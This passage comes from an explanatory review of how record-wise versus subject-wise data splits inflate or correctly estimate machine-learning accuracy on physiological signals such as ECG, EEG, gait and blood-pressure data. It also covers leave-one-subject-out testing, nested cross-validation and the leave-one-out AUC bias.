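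Bragança and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gholamiangonabadi and colleagues with six deep network designs. Accuracy was 99.85% in ten-fold cross-validation and 85.1% with one person left out of training. These gaps of 13 to 15 percentage points are large, but in both cases the models still labelled about 85% of new people's activities correctly, so they had learned a good deal about movement that carried over to new people.

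### Heartbeats: rare types suffer most

In heartbeat classification the label can change from one beat to the next, but most beats are normal. *Beyond MIT-BIH*, by Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues, reports that most deep-learning studies rely on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 ECG recordings from a single centre. The recordings last about half an hour each and contain 109,494 labelled beats from 47 patients.

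*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a standard split came about. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation had specified which types of beat a classifier should detect and how to report the results, but not how to divide patients between training and test sets. Many researchers put beats from the same patient in both sets and reported accuracies close to 100%. De Chazal and colleagues instead proposed a fixed inter-patient split, with 22 recordings for training and 22 for testing. They left out the four recordings that contained beats triggered by an artificial pacemaker.

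Even this split has a small leak, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same patient and one is in each half. *HAT-ECG* (2026), which presents a network for classifying heartbeats, describes its test patients as completely unseen. Its split is slightly different, but it also trains on recording 201 and tests on 202. One recording out of 21 or 22 is unlikely to change the results much, and any effect would probably make them look better.

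A recent reanalysis shows how much the choice of split can matter. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, tested an existing convolutional network on MIT-BIH with a random split of beats and with de Chazal's split. They measured recall, the share of beats of a given type that the network finds:

| Type of beat | Recall, random split | Recall, de Chazal's split |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (an early beat that starts above the ventricles) | 90.0% | 9.7% |
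| Fusion (a normal and a ventricular beat combined) | 87.5% | 0.5% |

These beats are harder to classify without examples of the patient's other beats, which helps explain the collapse. A supraventricular beat has almost the same main spike as a normal one and differs mostly in its timing and in a small wave before the spike, so it is easier to spot with examples of that patient's normal beats. A fusion beat is a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat, so its shape depends on what both look like in that patient. A random split puts labelled examples of all these beats from the test patients into the training set. It also lets the network train on nearly every patient, whereas de Chazal's training half contains only about half of them, so some of the gap may come from training on more patients rather than from training on the test patients themselves.

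Overall accuracy hides most of this. A program that labelled every beat normal would be 89% accurate on de Chazal's test half. Silva and colleagues describe a network that was 98.26% accurate when 70% of the data went to training and 30% to testing, and 92.07% accurate on new patients. On de Chazal's mix of beats, that six-point drop would take the network most of the way down to the accuracy of a program that labels every beat normal.

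*HAT-ECG* reports a similar fall in accuracy, from 99.69% with a random split of beats to 90.81% when the training and test beats came from different patients. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers reached the higher one after duplicating beats of the rarer types to balance the classes. When they removed common beats instead, accuracy with a random split was 96.97%.

### Deep networks on brain recordings

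Deep networks compute their own features from the raw signal, but like simpler models they can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. Brookshire and colleagues tested a convolutional network on their memory-clinic recordings, keeping its design unchanged from an earlier study. With a record-wise split, the network distinguished Alzheimer's patients from the comparison group with 99.8% accuracy, and it came close to that within the first 15 passes through the training data. With a subject-wise split, accuracy was 53.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

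The study had 98 people in two equal groups. According to the formula, a network that used no disease signal would have to match 99.6% of segments to the right person to score 99.8%. Brookshire and colleagues did not measure identification directly, but a rate that high is plausible because each person's single recording supplied 150 two-second segments.

Their seizure experiment used a state label. They took equal amounts of EEG with and without seizures from each of the 14 epilepsy patients, so identifying the patient alone would give only 50% accuracy. Accuracy was still 79.1% with a record-wise split and 65.1% with a subject-wise one, a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 47 for Alzheimer's disease. The researchers suggest that the network may have used different patterns to detect seizures in different patients, which would help only with patients it had trained on.

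Some of those 14 points may also come from having parts of the same seizure in both sets. The average seizure lasted about a minute, so cutting it into 1.5-second segments gave about 40. A random split would put most of these in the training set and leave a few for testing. The experiment cannot separate the gain from training on the same patient from the gain from training on the same seizure.

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues trained more than 100,000 models using four network designs in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025). Two of their tasks had trait labels: Parkinson's disease or healthy control in 81 people, and Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither in 88. With a record-wise split, three of the four designs reached almost 100% balanced accuracy on both tasks. With a subject-wise split, the smallest network did best, with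 medians of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where chance is 33%. A larger network fell to 53.3% for Parkinson's disease, barely above chance.

In the third task, 106 people opened and closed their left or right fist or imagined doing so. Everyone performed all four versions, so recognising the person was not enough to predict the label. The gap in scores between the splits was much smaller than in the other two tasks, and even the record-wise scores were fairly low. The smallest network's median score on new people was 54.7%, against 25% by chance. The pattern across the three tasks fits the idea that near-perfect scores are possible when each person always has the same label, though the tasks also differ in difficulty and recording method.

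When Del Pup and colleagues held out one person at a time in the disease tasks, accuracy for some people was close to zero. They explain that a network that has learned to recognise individuals will give a new person the label of whoever they most resemble, so if the two have opposite diagnoses, nearly every segment will be mislabelled. A network that detects the disease imperfectly could produce the same result, because a person's segments are all alike and a patient with unusual brain activity might get the wrong label every time. Accuracy near zero therefore does not show whether the network has learned to recognise people or the disease.

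### Overlapping windows add a second leak

Many researchers cut recordings into overlapping windows to get more training examples. With two-second windows that start one second apart, each window shares half of its signal with the one before and the other half with the one after. If a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, a test window in the middle of a recording has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one neighbour in the training set and a 64% chance (0.8²) of having both. When both are in the training set, the model has trained on every moment of the test window.

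Leakage between segments that overlap or were recorded close together is a separate problem from subject overlap, and either can occur without the other. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, a person's records had no order in time and shared no signal, yet record-wise testing was still badly biased. Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's segments did not overlap either. Khan and colleagues' recordings came from one watermelon, so there were no subjects to tell apart, but splitting the recordings at random still raised accuracy because segments recorded close together are alike even when they share no signal.

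Overlapping windows help a model in different ways depending on the label. With a trait label, a nearly identical window in the training set makes the person especially easy to recognise. With a state label, neighbouring windows usually come from the same activity or seizure, so the model can copy a neighbour's label without learning anything general about that person's movements or brain activity. Bragança and colleagues cite an activity-recognition experiment by Dehghani and colleagues in which ordinary k-fold cross-validation raised performance by about 10% over subject-wise testing when windows did not overlap, and by as much as 16% when they did.

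Both leaks are present in the record-wise results of Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, who used two-second windows with 50% overlap. The data came from 121 children, about half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and from 149 adults, 100 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Aggul trained random forests on 252 features per window, mostly measures of power in different frequency bands:

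| Condition | Balanced accuracy, random windows | Balanced accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 95.59% | 60.98% |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.02% | 56.17% |

The drop was about 35 percentage points in both groups, although they differed in age, diagnosis, equipment and activity during the recording. The random split introduced both subject overlap and window overlap, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

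Neural networks did somewhat better on new children. The best of the four that Aggul tried had a balanced accuracy of 73.2% when it combined all of a child's windows into one diagnosis. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026), which used the same recordings, reports 72.7% accuracy for a small convolutional network. In that study, models that used hand-chosen frequency features lost more than 24 percentage points when the split changed from record-wise to subject-wise. The similar results from the two networks suggest that the recordings contain something related to ADHD that carries over between these children, though far less than the 96% from random windows implied.

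A subject-wise split removes both leaks, because overlapping windows always come from the same person and so stay on the same side of the split. Researchers who want to test a model on people in its training data have to handle overlap separately, for example by training on the earlier part of each recording, testing on the later part, and discarding any windows that cross the boundary.

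## What each kind of split measures, and the dispute over it

Holding out whole people measures how well a model works on new people, while holding out later recordings measures how well it works on people in its training data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a dispute over Saeb and colleagues' paper on record-wise testing. Two of that paper's reviewers explain their reservations, the mathematician Max Little in a critique and Gaël Varoquaux of the French research institute INRIA in a more sympathetic comment, and Saeb and colleagues reply. The dispute was mainly about which population a test score describes.

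### The case for subject-wise testing

Little identifies three claims in the original paper. The first is that subject-wise testing mimics real diagnosis, where the model has no earlier records from the patient. The second is that it therefore correctly estimates the error on new patients. The third is that record-wise testing underestimates the error, because having records from the same person in both the training and test sets makes the sets dependent.

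All three assume that people are independent draws from a population, and that one person's records depend on each other because they come from the same body. Saeb and colleagues had not stated this assumption explicitly, and Little understood it only during the review. Little objects that the original paper contains no direct test of the assumption, although researchers can check whether it fits a given dataset.

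### Little's counter-model

Little proposes a different account. Take a dataset of N people, and suppose that each record arises in two steps: pick one of the N people at random, then draw a record from that person's own distribution. Statisticians call this a mixture model. If everyone is equally likely to be picked, the distribution of a record x is the average of the personal distributions:

P(x) = [P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + P_N(x)] / N

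Each person's records form a cluster, so a model can still use identity as a shortcut. But every record is drawn independently from the same distribution, P(x), so the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as the standard theory of cross-validation requires.

In this model, a random split of i.i.d. records leaves both sets i.i.d., so record-wise testing creates no dependence between them, contrary to the third claim. This also undermines the first claim, because there is no dependence for a subject-wise split to remove. If person 7 is held out, the test records come from P₇ and the training records come from the average of everyone else's distributions. Because these distributions differ, Little concludes that subject-wise testing does not estimate the error correctly, contrary to the second claim.

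Little supports the model with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one voice feature, every held-out person's values differed significantly from those of the remaining people. Successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated (average absolute correlation 0.06). Little takes this as evidence that a person's records are effectively independent, and so prefers the simpler mixture model.

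### Independent for whom?

The mathematics of the counter-model is sound, but it describes new records from the same N people. In the example of four walkers, each with a constant speed, the record-wise accuracy of 100% is correct for another stride from any of the four. That figure doesn't apply to a fifth walker, who is not part of the mixture. If the mixture covered everyone in the population, nearly every draw would pick a different person, so the dataset would have about one record per person and the two kinds of split would be the same.

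Whether a person's records are independent also depends on what is held fixed. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, the disease effect aβ and the personal component bu are constant for a given person and only cv changes between records, so two of that person's records are uncorrelated. For a person drawn at random from a population that is half patients, both records contain the same unknown aβ and bu, and their correlation is:

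(a² + b²) / (a² + b² + c²)

This is the intraclass correlation, which was 0.81 in the earlier example with b = 2 and c = 1. A serial correlation computed within one person subtracts that person's average, which removes aβ and bu and leaves only cv. That correlation would be close to zero in this simulation, even though record-wise testing was badly biased. Little's figure of 0.06 therefore cannot show that record-wise testing is safe for claims about new people.

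The mismatch in the voice data is not an argument against subject-wise testing either. If each person in the dataset differs from the others, the next patient will probably differ from them too, so a test that includes this mismatch resembles how a clinic would use the model.

Record-wise and subject-wise splits estimate different quantities, and both can give consistent estimates, meaning ones that approach the true value as the data grow. The record-wise estimate approaches the error on new records from the same people as more of their records are added, while the subject-wise estimate approaches the error on new people as more people are drawn at random from the population. Little acknowledges that other researchers have developed a theory of leave-subject-out testing for cases where people are independent of one another but each person's records are not.

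### The replies

Saeb and colleagues answered with a deliberately silly example in which record-wise testing on a small dataset would make it possible to "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose, because nose length helps to identify the person. They expect bias whenever the data contain subject-specific information that the model can learn. They also implied that start-ups based on diagnostic models tested record-wise would lose value.

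They also conceded that subject-wise testing estimates the error correctly only if the study recruits people at random from the population that will use the model. They acknowledged that a developer can also bias a subject-wise score by repeatedly adjusting the model after seeing its test results.

Varoquaux offers a way to state the disagreement formally. Let y be the labels, X the signals, Z a set of indicators showing which person each record came from, and e random noise. Then:

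y = f(X, Z) + e

or, if the relationships are linear:

y = Xw + Zu + e

Here w holds the effects of the signal, and u holds one offset per person. A model can estimate a person's offset from their training records, but a stranger has no training records and so no estimated offset. Cross-validation tries to estimate the average error on new data, also averaged over the training sets that the researchers might have collected:

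E_train [ E_(y, X) [ error(y, f̂_train(X)) ] ]

In this expression, E means an average and f̂_train is the model fitted to a given training set. The formula doesn't specify whether to average over Z or condition on it. For a claim about new people, Varoquaux averages over Z, which means keeping all of a person's records on the same side of the split. For a forecast about a known person, the average is conditional on Z, so the person has records on both sides, and the test records must be the later ones.

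The same reasoning applies to other groupings. Varoquaux and colleagues held out whole imaging centres to test whether a diagnosis from brain scans would carry over between them.

### Three uses and the tests that fit them

Which split is right depends on what the model will have from a person when it makes a prediction:

| Use | Labelled records available from the person | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
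| Diagnosing a stranger | None | Hold out whole people |
| Tracking a known patient | Those recorded so far | Train on earlier records, test on later ones |
| Device calibrated to each new user | A short first recording | Hold out whole people, calibrate on the start of their data, test on the rest |

When a model must diagnose people who were not in its training data, Saeb and colleagues' position holds, and Little's mixture describes the wrong population. Subject-wise splitting has since become a common minimum standard. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) requires it for any claim that a model works on new users.

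When a model will track a known patient, a subject-wise split withholds information that the model would have in practice. In their original paper, Saeb and colleagues recommended splitting by time in this case. Suppose a clinic records a patient weekly for 20 weeks, and the symptoms worsen in week 11. A model trained on weeks 1 to 10 has no example of this patient's worse state. A random split that puts 16 of the weeks in the training set includes, on average, eight of the ten weeks from week 11 onward. The model can then label week 12 correctly by comparing it with weeks 11 and 13, although a clinic making that prediction in week 12 would not yet have the week 13 recording. On average, half of the person's other records in a random split come from after the one being predicted.

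For a device that each user calibrates, a subject-wise test without calibration is too strict because it leaves out the user's first recording, while a random split is too generous because it supplies labelled records from the whole period of use. Two papers show how to test such a device. *Synergistic Blood Pressure Estimation via Contactless mmWave Radar and Imaging Photoplethysmography* (2026) tests a blood-pressure method on 15 healthy people. In each round, 13 people supplied the training data, one was used to choose settings and one to test the model. The model was calibrated on the first 10% of the test person's recording. *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation* (2026), which presents a method for converting one body signal into another, likewise adapts the model on the earliest part of an unseen person's session and tests it on the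 later part.

A random record-wise split matches none of the three uses, but it does match a narrower task, in which an expert has labelled a random 80% of a set of recordings and wants a program to label the rest. In that task, the people are fixed and the order of the records doesn't matter, as in Little's mixture. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals for Parkinson's Disease* takes a similar view. It uses its tests on single gait cycles and whole walks to measure how well features separate the classes, but warns against reading the results as estimates of diagnostic performance when the same people have repeated recordings.

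### How much calibration a new walker needs

Calibration can greatly improve results when people perform the same activity in different ways. *Outdoor Walking Classification Based on Inertial Measurement Unit and Foot Pressure Sensor* describes how Kobayashi and colleagues used a smartphone's sensors to recognise six walking surfaces. Accuracy was 44.9% on people left out of training and 83.5% when the training data included the test users. Only four of the 17 surface-recognition studies that the paper found had tested on people left out of training.

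In *Estimating individual minimum calibration for deep-learning with predictive performance recovery* (2023), Lam, Rish and Dixon measured how much data it takes to close such a gap. Thirty healthy young adults walked on nine surfaces wearing motion sensors on their legs. The researchers trained a network with a subject-wise split, then trained it further on a few gait cycles from each new person. One gait cycle per surface raised the F1 score by 70%. With ten per surface, the network did as well as one trained with a random split.

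In this task, the random-split score was therefore a fair guide to a well-calibrated device's performance. This supports Little's view that the score can be a valid estimate of something. But the score alone would not have shown that each new user must supply about 90 labelled gait cycles covering all nine surfaces. *Outdoor Walking Classification* notes that such calibration is not always feasible.

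The uncalibrated network also had a lot of room for improvement. Its F1 score was at most 0.59, because a 70% increase from anything higher would exceed the maximum of 1. *Generalizability of deep learning models for predicting outdoor irregular walking surfaces*, an earlier study by Shah, Flood and colleagues with 30 walkers and nine surfaces, also compared random and subject-wise splits. It reached 0.78 with a subject-wise split, according to *Outdoor Walking Classification*. A better starting model might need less calibration.

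This kind of calibration suits state labels, because a user can walk on gravel and tell the device that it was gravel. It doesn't suit a trait label such as a Parkinson's diagnosis, which users can't supply unless they have already been diagnosed. For trait labels, a device can adapt to a new person only with unlabelled recordings, or with labels for something other than the trait.

In blood-pressure research, calibration usually means taking a reading with an ordinary inflatable cuff, so a device that needs frequent calibration offers little beyond the cuff itself. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026) recommends interpreting the results of calibrated models as predictions of change since calibration, not of absolute blood pressure. Potail and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a device needs calibration and how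 accurate it remains hours, days or weeks later.

### A defence of within-subject splits

Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues (2026), in *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring*, defend training and testing models on the same people. Their ring uses eight electrodes to measure electrical impedance in the finger, and neural networks estimate blood pressure from these measurements. They argue that whether a split leaks depends on the claim the researchers make. Their main aim was to learn whether the ring's data could support accurate estimates, and which inputs and network designs worked best. They do not claim that the models work for unseen people, or for new data from people already in the study.

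This principle is sound and agrees with Varoquaux's distinction. It also requires researchers to claim only what the split can test, and Ha and colleagues' additional experiments show how narrow those claims must be. They recorded 96 healthy people, set five aside, and put nine-tenths of each remaining person's samples in the training set. With this split, the model they highlight had an average absolute error of 4.7 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings. On the five people set aside, the errors of the 20 models ranged from 13.4 to 18.8 mmHg. When the researchers retrained the models with whole people held out, the errors ranged from 9.2 to 19.2 mmHg. Systolic pressure in the dataset had a standard deviation of 15.2 mmHg, so always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 12 mmHg if the values followed a bell curve.

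The advantage of some designs over others did not carry over to new people either. On people in the training set, the best linear model had an error of 13.4 mmHg, almost three times that of the highlighted network. On the five unseen people, all the designs did similarly badly. Ha and colleagues conclude that the better networks' strength in learning individual patterns did not extend to new people. A within-subject comparison can therefore help a developer choose a design for known users, but it is a poor basis for choosing one for new users.

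The within-subject split did not test forecasting either. The researchers shuffled each person's samples across the whole experiment before removing those that overlapped between the training and test sets, so a test sample could still have training samples from shortly before and after it. They examined forecasting separately by bringing five participants back several months later for five consecutive days. Four types of model, each trained on one person's original data, had an average waveform error of 11.9 mmHg on the first day and 22.5 mmHg on the fifth. Retraining on the previous four days reduced the fifth-day error only to 20.2 mmHg, whereas adding half of the fifth day's data reduced it to 6.6 mmHg.

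One participant accounts for much of the increase. Before same-day calibration, that person's error on the fifth day was between 51 and 60 mmHg, compared with 8 to 22 mmHg for the others. The results show that a low error on shuffled data from known people does not guarantee a low error for the same people on another day, but five people are too few to establish how quickly such a ring typically loses accuracy.

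### Underfitting or identity?

Little also proposes underfitting as an explanation for the gap between the two kinds of score. On this view, leaving out a person removes part of the pattern, so the model fails to learn the full relationship between signal and label. A low subject-wise score may therefore reflect missing data rather than the loss of an identity shortcut.

In activity recognition, underfitting explains part of the gap, since the error on new people in Saeb and colleagues' smartphone data fell as the number of training subjects rose. But a model trained on two people, including the test person, had 2% error, while one trained on 29 people other than the test person had about 7%. The number of training subjects can't explain that difference. The 7% is a valid estimate of the error on new people, whether or not the cause is underfitting.

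A diagnostic model can underfit when the disease takes several forms. If only one patient in a study has a strong tremor, a model trained without that patient has no example of a strong tremor and may classify them as healthy. In a larger study, other patients would supply the missing examples, and the subject-wise score would rise. A poor score from a small study therefore describes the models trained on that sample and does not prove that the signal is useless for diagnosis. Little's objection is correct on this point, but underfitting alone cannot explain the gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores, since record-wise scores can stay high even when researchers assign the diagnoses at random.

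In the ring study, Ha and colleagues found that the blood-pressure waveforms of the five unseen people were about 2.6 times as far from the training data as those in the usual within-subject test sets. They attribute the poor results to this mismatch and to having too few people in the training data, which is close to Little's argument. Their explanation is a reason to collect data from more people, but it doesn't make the within-subject error a better estimate of the error for a new user.

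Little is also right, more generally, that changing the test does not repair the model. Under a subject-wise split, a network can still reduce its training error by memorising the people in the training set, but this no longer raises its test score. Varoquaux agrees that changing the cross-validation method can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it. Little also points out that splitting by subject does not help if the patients are all older than the healthy subjects.

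Little suggests running both kinds of split and investigating any unexpected difference. This is easy and useful, but the difference can combine several effects: recognition of the person, examples of how that person moves, neighbouring records from the same moment, and a change in the number of people used for training. Researchers can remove the last effect by training two models on equal numbers of people and records, one with some of the test person's records and the other with a different person's records in their place. Any remaining difference then comes from having the test person in the training set. If the model is predicting a diagnosis, that difference could still come from either recognising the person or learning how the disease shows in them.

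## Designing tests on unseen people, including leave-one-subject-out

Researchers who split their data by subject still have to decide how many subjects to hold out at a time, how to choose the model's settings without using the test subjects' data, and how to combine many small tests into one score. Each choice can bias the result, and information from the test data can leak into training even when no subject is in both sets.

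### Three ways to hold people out

In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO), the researcher holds out one person at a time, trains a new model on everyone else's records, and tests it on the held-out person's records. A study of 72 people needs 72 models, and each record gets one prediction, from a model trained without any of that person's data.

Grouped k-fold cross-validation works like ordinary k-fold, except that the researcher assigns whole people, not individual records, to the k groups. Each round tests the model on several people it was not trained on.

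With a fixed held-out group, the researcher chooses the test people before any modelling and scores the finished model on them once. This design needs the least computation and lets different teams compare models on the same people, but the test group can be very small. *IMU-Bench* (Li, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) compares models of wrist motion-sensor data. It held out 20% of the people in each of three activity datasets, which left two, two and six test people. One of the two-person groups supplied 2,661 test windows, but one person with unusual movements could still change the score a great deal.

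For a study of 72 people, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Models to train | People in each training set | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSO | 72 | 71 | 72 |
| Grouped three-fold | 3 | 48 | 72 |
| Fixed group of 20% | 1 | 58 | 14 |

Models trained on fewer people usually do worse on new people, as in Saeb and colleagues' smartphone data, so tests with small training sets usually underestimate how well a final model trained on everyone would do. Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing reduces this problem because it leaves out only one person at a time.

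In the other two designs, the score also depends on which people are in which group. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) shows one reason, using models that recognise facial movements. Across three folds with no people in common, the proportion of samples showing a movement differed by more than 10 percentage points for two of the movements. The F1 score depends on that proportion, so it can change even if the model is equally good on every fold. Repeating grouped k-fold with new random groups and averaging the results reduces this noise.

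*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) proves that leave-one-out has no noise from the choice of split, because there is only one way to leave out each case in turn. A leave-one-subject-out score can still be imprecise, since a study that recruited 72 other people would get a different score.

### Choosing settings without the test people

Most models have settings that the developer must choose, such as the depth of a decision tree. Suppose a researcher runs LOSO with each of 50 settings and reports the best score. No model trained on its test person, but the researcher used the test people's labels to choose the setting, so the best of the 50 noisy scores will tend to be too high.

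Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting a second subject-wise split inside the first:

1. Set one person aside.
2. Divide the remaining people into, say, three groups, and run grouped three-fold cross-validation with every candidate setting.
3. Take the setting with the best average score and retrain on all the remaining people.
4. Test that model once on the person set aside, then return to step 1 with the next person.

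The inner split must also keep each person's data together, or the search will favour settings that help the model memorise individuals. Different rounds may pick different settings, so the final score describes the whole procedure, including the search, not any single model. With 72 people and 20 candidate settings, the researcher has to train 4,392 models.

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, compared these designs on 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Each person made between five and ten hops while cameras and force plates recorded the movement. The label was whether the person had agreed, on a questionnaire, that they were afraid of injuring themselves by accident. Half had agreed and half had not. This is a trait label. The researchers tested ten kinds of classifier, four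 of which appear here:

| Classifier | Record-wise ten-fold | LOSO | Nested LOSO | Grouped three-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Extra trees (many randomised decision trees) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Extra trees looked 21 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression under record-wise testing, but the difference was only two points under LOSO. Logistic regression is too simple to memorise many individuals, so it gained less from having the test people in its training data. Grouped three-fold accuracy was equal to or slightly below LOSO accuracy for nine of the ten classifiers, as expected when training on 48 people instead of 71.

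In Karbalaie and colleagues' comparison, nested and plain leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) scores never differed by more than 0.02. They recommend the nested design because it removes the bias from tuning, but their plain LOSO runs used default settings, so tuning could not have biased them. The close agreement shows that tuning made little difference on these data, but not how much the score would have risen if they had tuned on the test people.

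Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across people in leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing, but 0.03 to 0.04 across the three groups of 24 people. A person's hops resemble each other and share a label, so a model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Averaging over 24 people reduces this variation. If the 72 people's results are independent, a standard deviation of 0.34 gives the average LOSO accuracy a standard error of about 0.04, which is too imprecise to rank classifiers whose accuracies ran from 0.63 to 0.69. When the researchers ranked the ten classifiers separately for each person, the average ranks under LOSO ran from 5.2 to 6.1, close to the 5.5 that equally good classifiers would get.

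Computing time was a problem only for LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another. Based on the reported time per fold, it needed about five minutes for grouped three-fold, just under three hours for LOSO and five and a half hours for nested LOSO. Logistic regression took less than two seconds in total, even with nesting.

### When a test set contains only one class

The AUC compares patients with controls, so a test set needs at least one of each. If the label is a trait, a LOSO test set has only one class because it holds one person, and the AUC is undefined in every round. Recall is also undefined whenever that person is healthy, because the test set then contains no patients. With state labels such as walking and sitting, each person can supply both classes, so both metrics can be computed.

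Researchers usually get around this by pooling the predictions from all rounds and computing a single AUC, which ranks scores from different models against each other. Suppose one model gives its test control a score of 0.3 and its test patient 0.4, while another model, whose scores run higher, gives 0.6 and 0.7. Both rank their own pair correctly, so the average AUC across rounds is 1. In the pooled ranking, the patient at 0.4 falls below the control at 0.6, so one of the four patient-control pairs is wrong and the AUC is 0.75.

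Pooling also exposes a subtler bias. Removing a patient leaves slightly fewer patients in the training set, and removing a control leaves slightly more. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that this happens in any leave-one-out test. Let N be the number of cases, μ the average label (1 for patients, 0 for controls) and y_j the label of the case left out. The average label in the training set is then:

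μ_−j = (Nμ − y_j) / (N − 1)

In leave-one-subject-out testing with N people, the share of patients in the training set is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the held-out person is a patient than when they are a control. With eight people, four of them patients, the share is 3/7 (43%) when a patient is held out and 4/7 (57%) when a control is. A model that finds nothing useful in the signal may output this share as its prediction. It then gives every control 0.57 and every patient 0.43, for a pooled AUC of 0. A model that outputs the negative of the share has an AUC of 1, although it doesn't use the test data either.

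On random data, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5, Austin and colleagues obtained an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for both random forests and nearest neighbours. Logistic regression scored lower because its predictions stayed closer to the training average. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, pulls predictions towards that average. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the most heavily regularised models had an AUC of zero on random data, and the least regularised averaged 0.48. Choosing settings by pooled leave-one-out AUC therefore favours weak regularisation, which also makes it easier for a model to memorise its training subjects.

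The effect is smaller when the signal is strong. Across 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 cases, correcting the bias raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, the gains were at most about 0.02. A reply in *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum for Stan, a statistics program, describes the bias as long known. According to the reply, the bias is smaller for measures that score each predicted probability smoothly, such as the log score, than for accuracy or AUC.

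These experiments left out single cases, but the same argument applies to LOSO when the label is a trait, because removing a person removes all their records, which share one label. The size of the resulting shift in label balance varies from person to person if people contribute different numbers of records. When the label is an activity and everyone performs every activity equally often, removing someone does not change the balance.

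Austin and colleagues' remedy is to also drop a random training case from the class opposite to the test case. In LOSO, that would mean dropping a person, so in the example of eight people, every model would train on three patients and three controls. Another solution is to hold out one patient and one control together, check which scores higher, and average over all such pairs. This also avoids comparing scores from different models, but a study with 36 people in each group would need 1,296 models.

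Grouped folds with equal shares of patients and controls need less computation. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) used eye movements to tell native from non-native readers. In runs with shuffled labels, where the AUC should be about 0.5, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones. Computing the AUC within each balanced fold gave 0.49 to 0.51. Adjusting the scores after prediction is less safe. When Austin and colleagues rescaled each model's predictions by its training predictions, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier scored above 0.8 on random data with very unequal classes.

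A pooled LOSO AUC of 0.4 is therefore not good evidence that a model has learned the relationship backwards. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), a study that predicts how cancer patients respond to treatment, gives the same warning about its own leave-one-out results. Its main measure is AUC within stratified folds.

Accuracy avoids the undefined AUC, but *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to these designs, warns that good overall accuracy under LOSO can hide poor detection of patients, and recommends reporting counts for each class. It also notes that pooling records gives more weight to people with many recordings, while averaging each person's accuracy counts everyone equally. The per-person average is usually more relevant to a claim about new people.

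### A voice audit that changed only the grouping

Published record-wise and subject-wise scores often come from different models or datasets. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis removed most of these differences by comparing both methods on the same 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. In both conditions, they trained the same kind of regularised linear model with the same class weighting and ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. They changed only whether the folds kept each person's recordings together.

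| AUC | Record-wise | Subject-wise | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all predictions | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 (0.087 to 0.330) |
| Average of the folds | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 (−0.021 to 0.371) |

For the pooled comparison, they repeatedly resampled the 32 people with replacement and recalculated the difference each time. This treats people as the independent units, which is necessary for a claim about new people. The interval for the fold averages is wider and includes zero, partly because there were only eight controls. Each subject-wise test fold had only one or two controls, so one person could change that fold's AUC drastically.

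The fold averages also suggest that pooling accounts for only a small part of the gap. Some of the rest may arise because the subject-wise models trained on about 26 of the 32 people, while the record-wise models trained on nearly all of them. The audit is therefore good evidence that the record-wise score was too high, but it doesn't show precisely how much of the gap came from recognising people.

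Datta and Miranda Soberanis decided against LOSO as their main test because the AUC would be undefined in most folds. But each person has only one diagnosis, so it would be undefined in every fold.

They also found a problem with GroupKFold, a routine in the Python library scikit-learn that makes subject-wise folds. Researchers often repeat cross-validation by shuffling the rows of the data and running the routine again. But GroupKFold, as the audit used it, assigned people to folds by how many records they had, without any randomness, so ten shuffles of the voice data produced the same folds every time. A study could report ten repeats that all tested the same division of people, and the small spread between them would make the result look more stable than it was.

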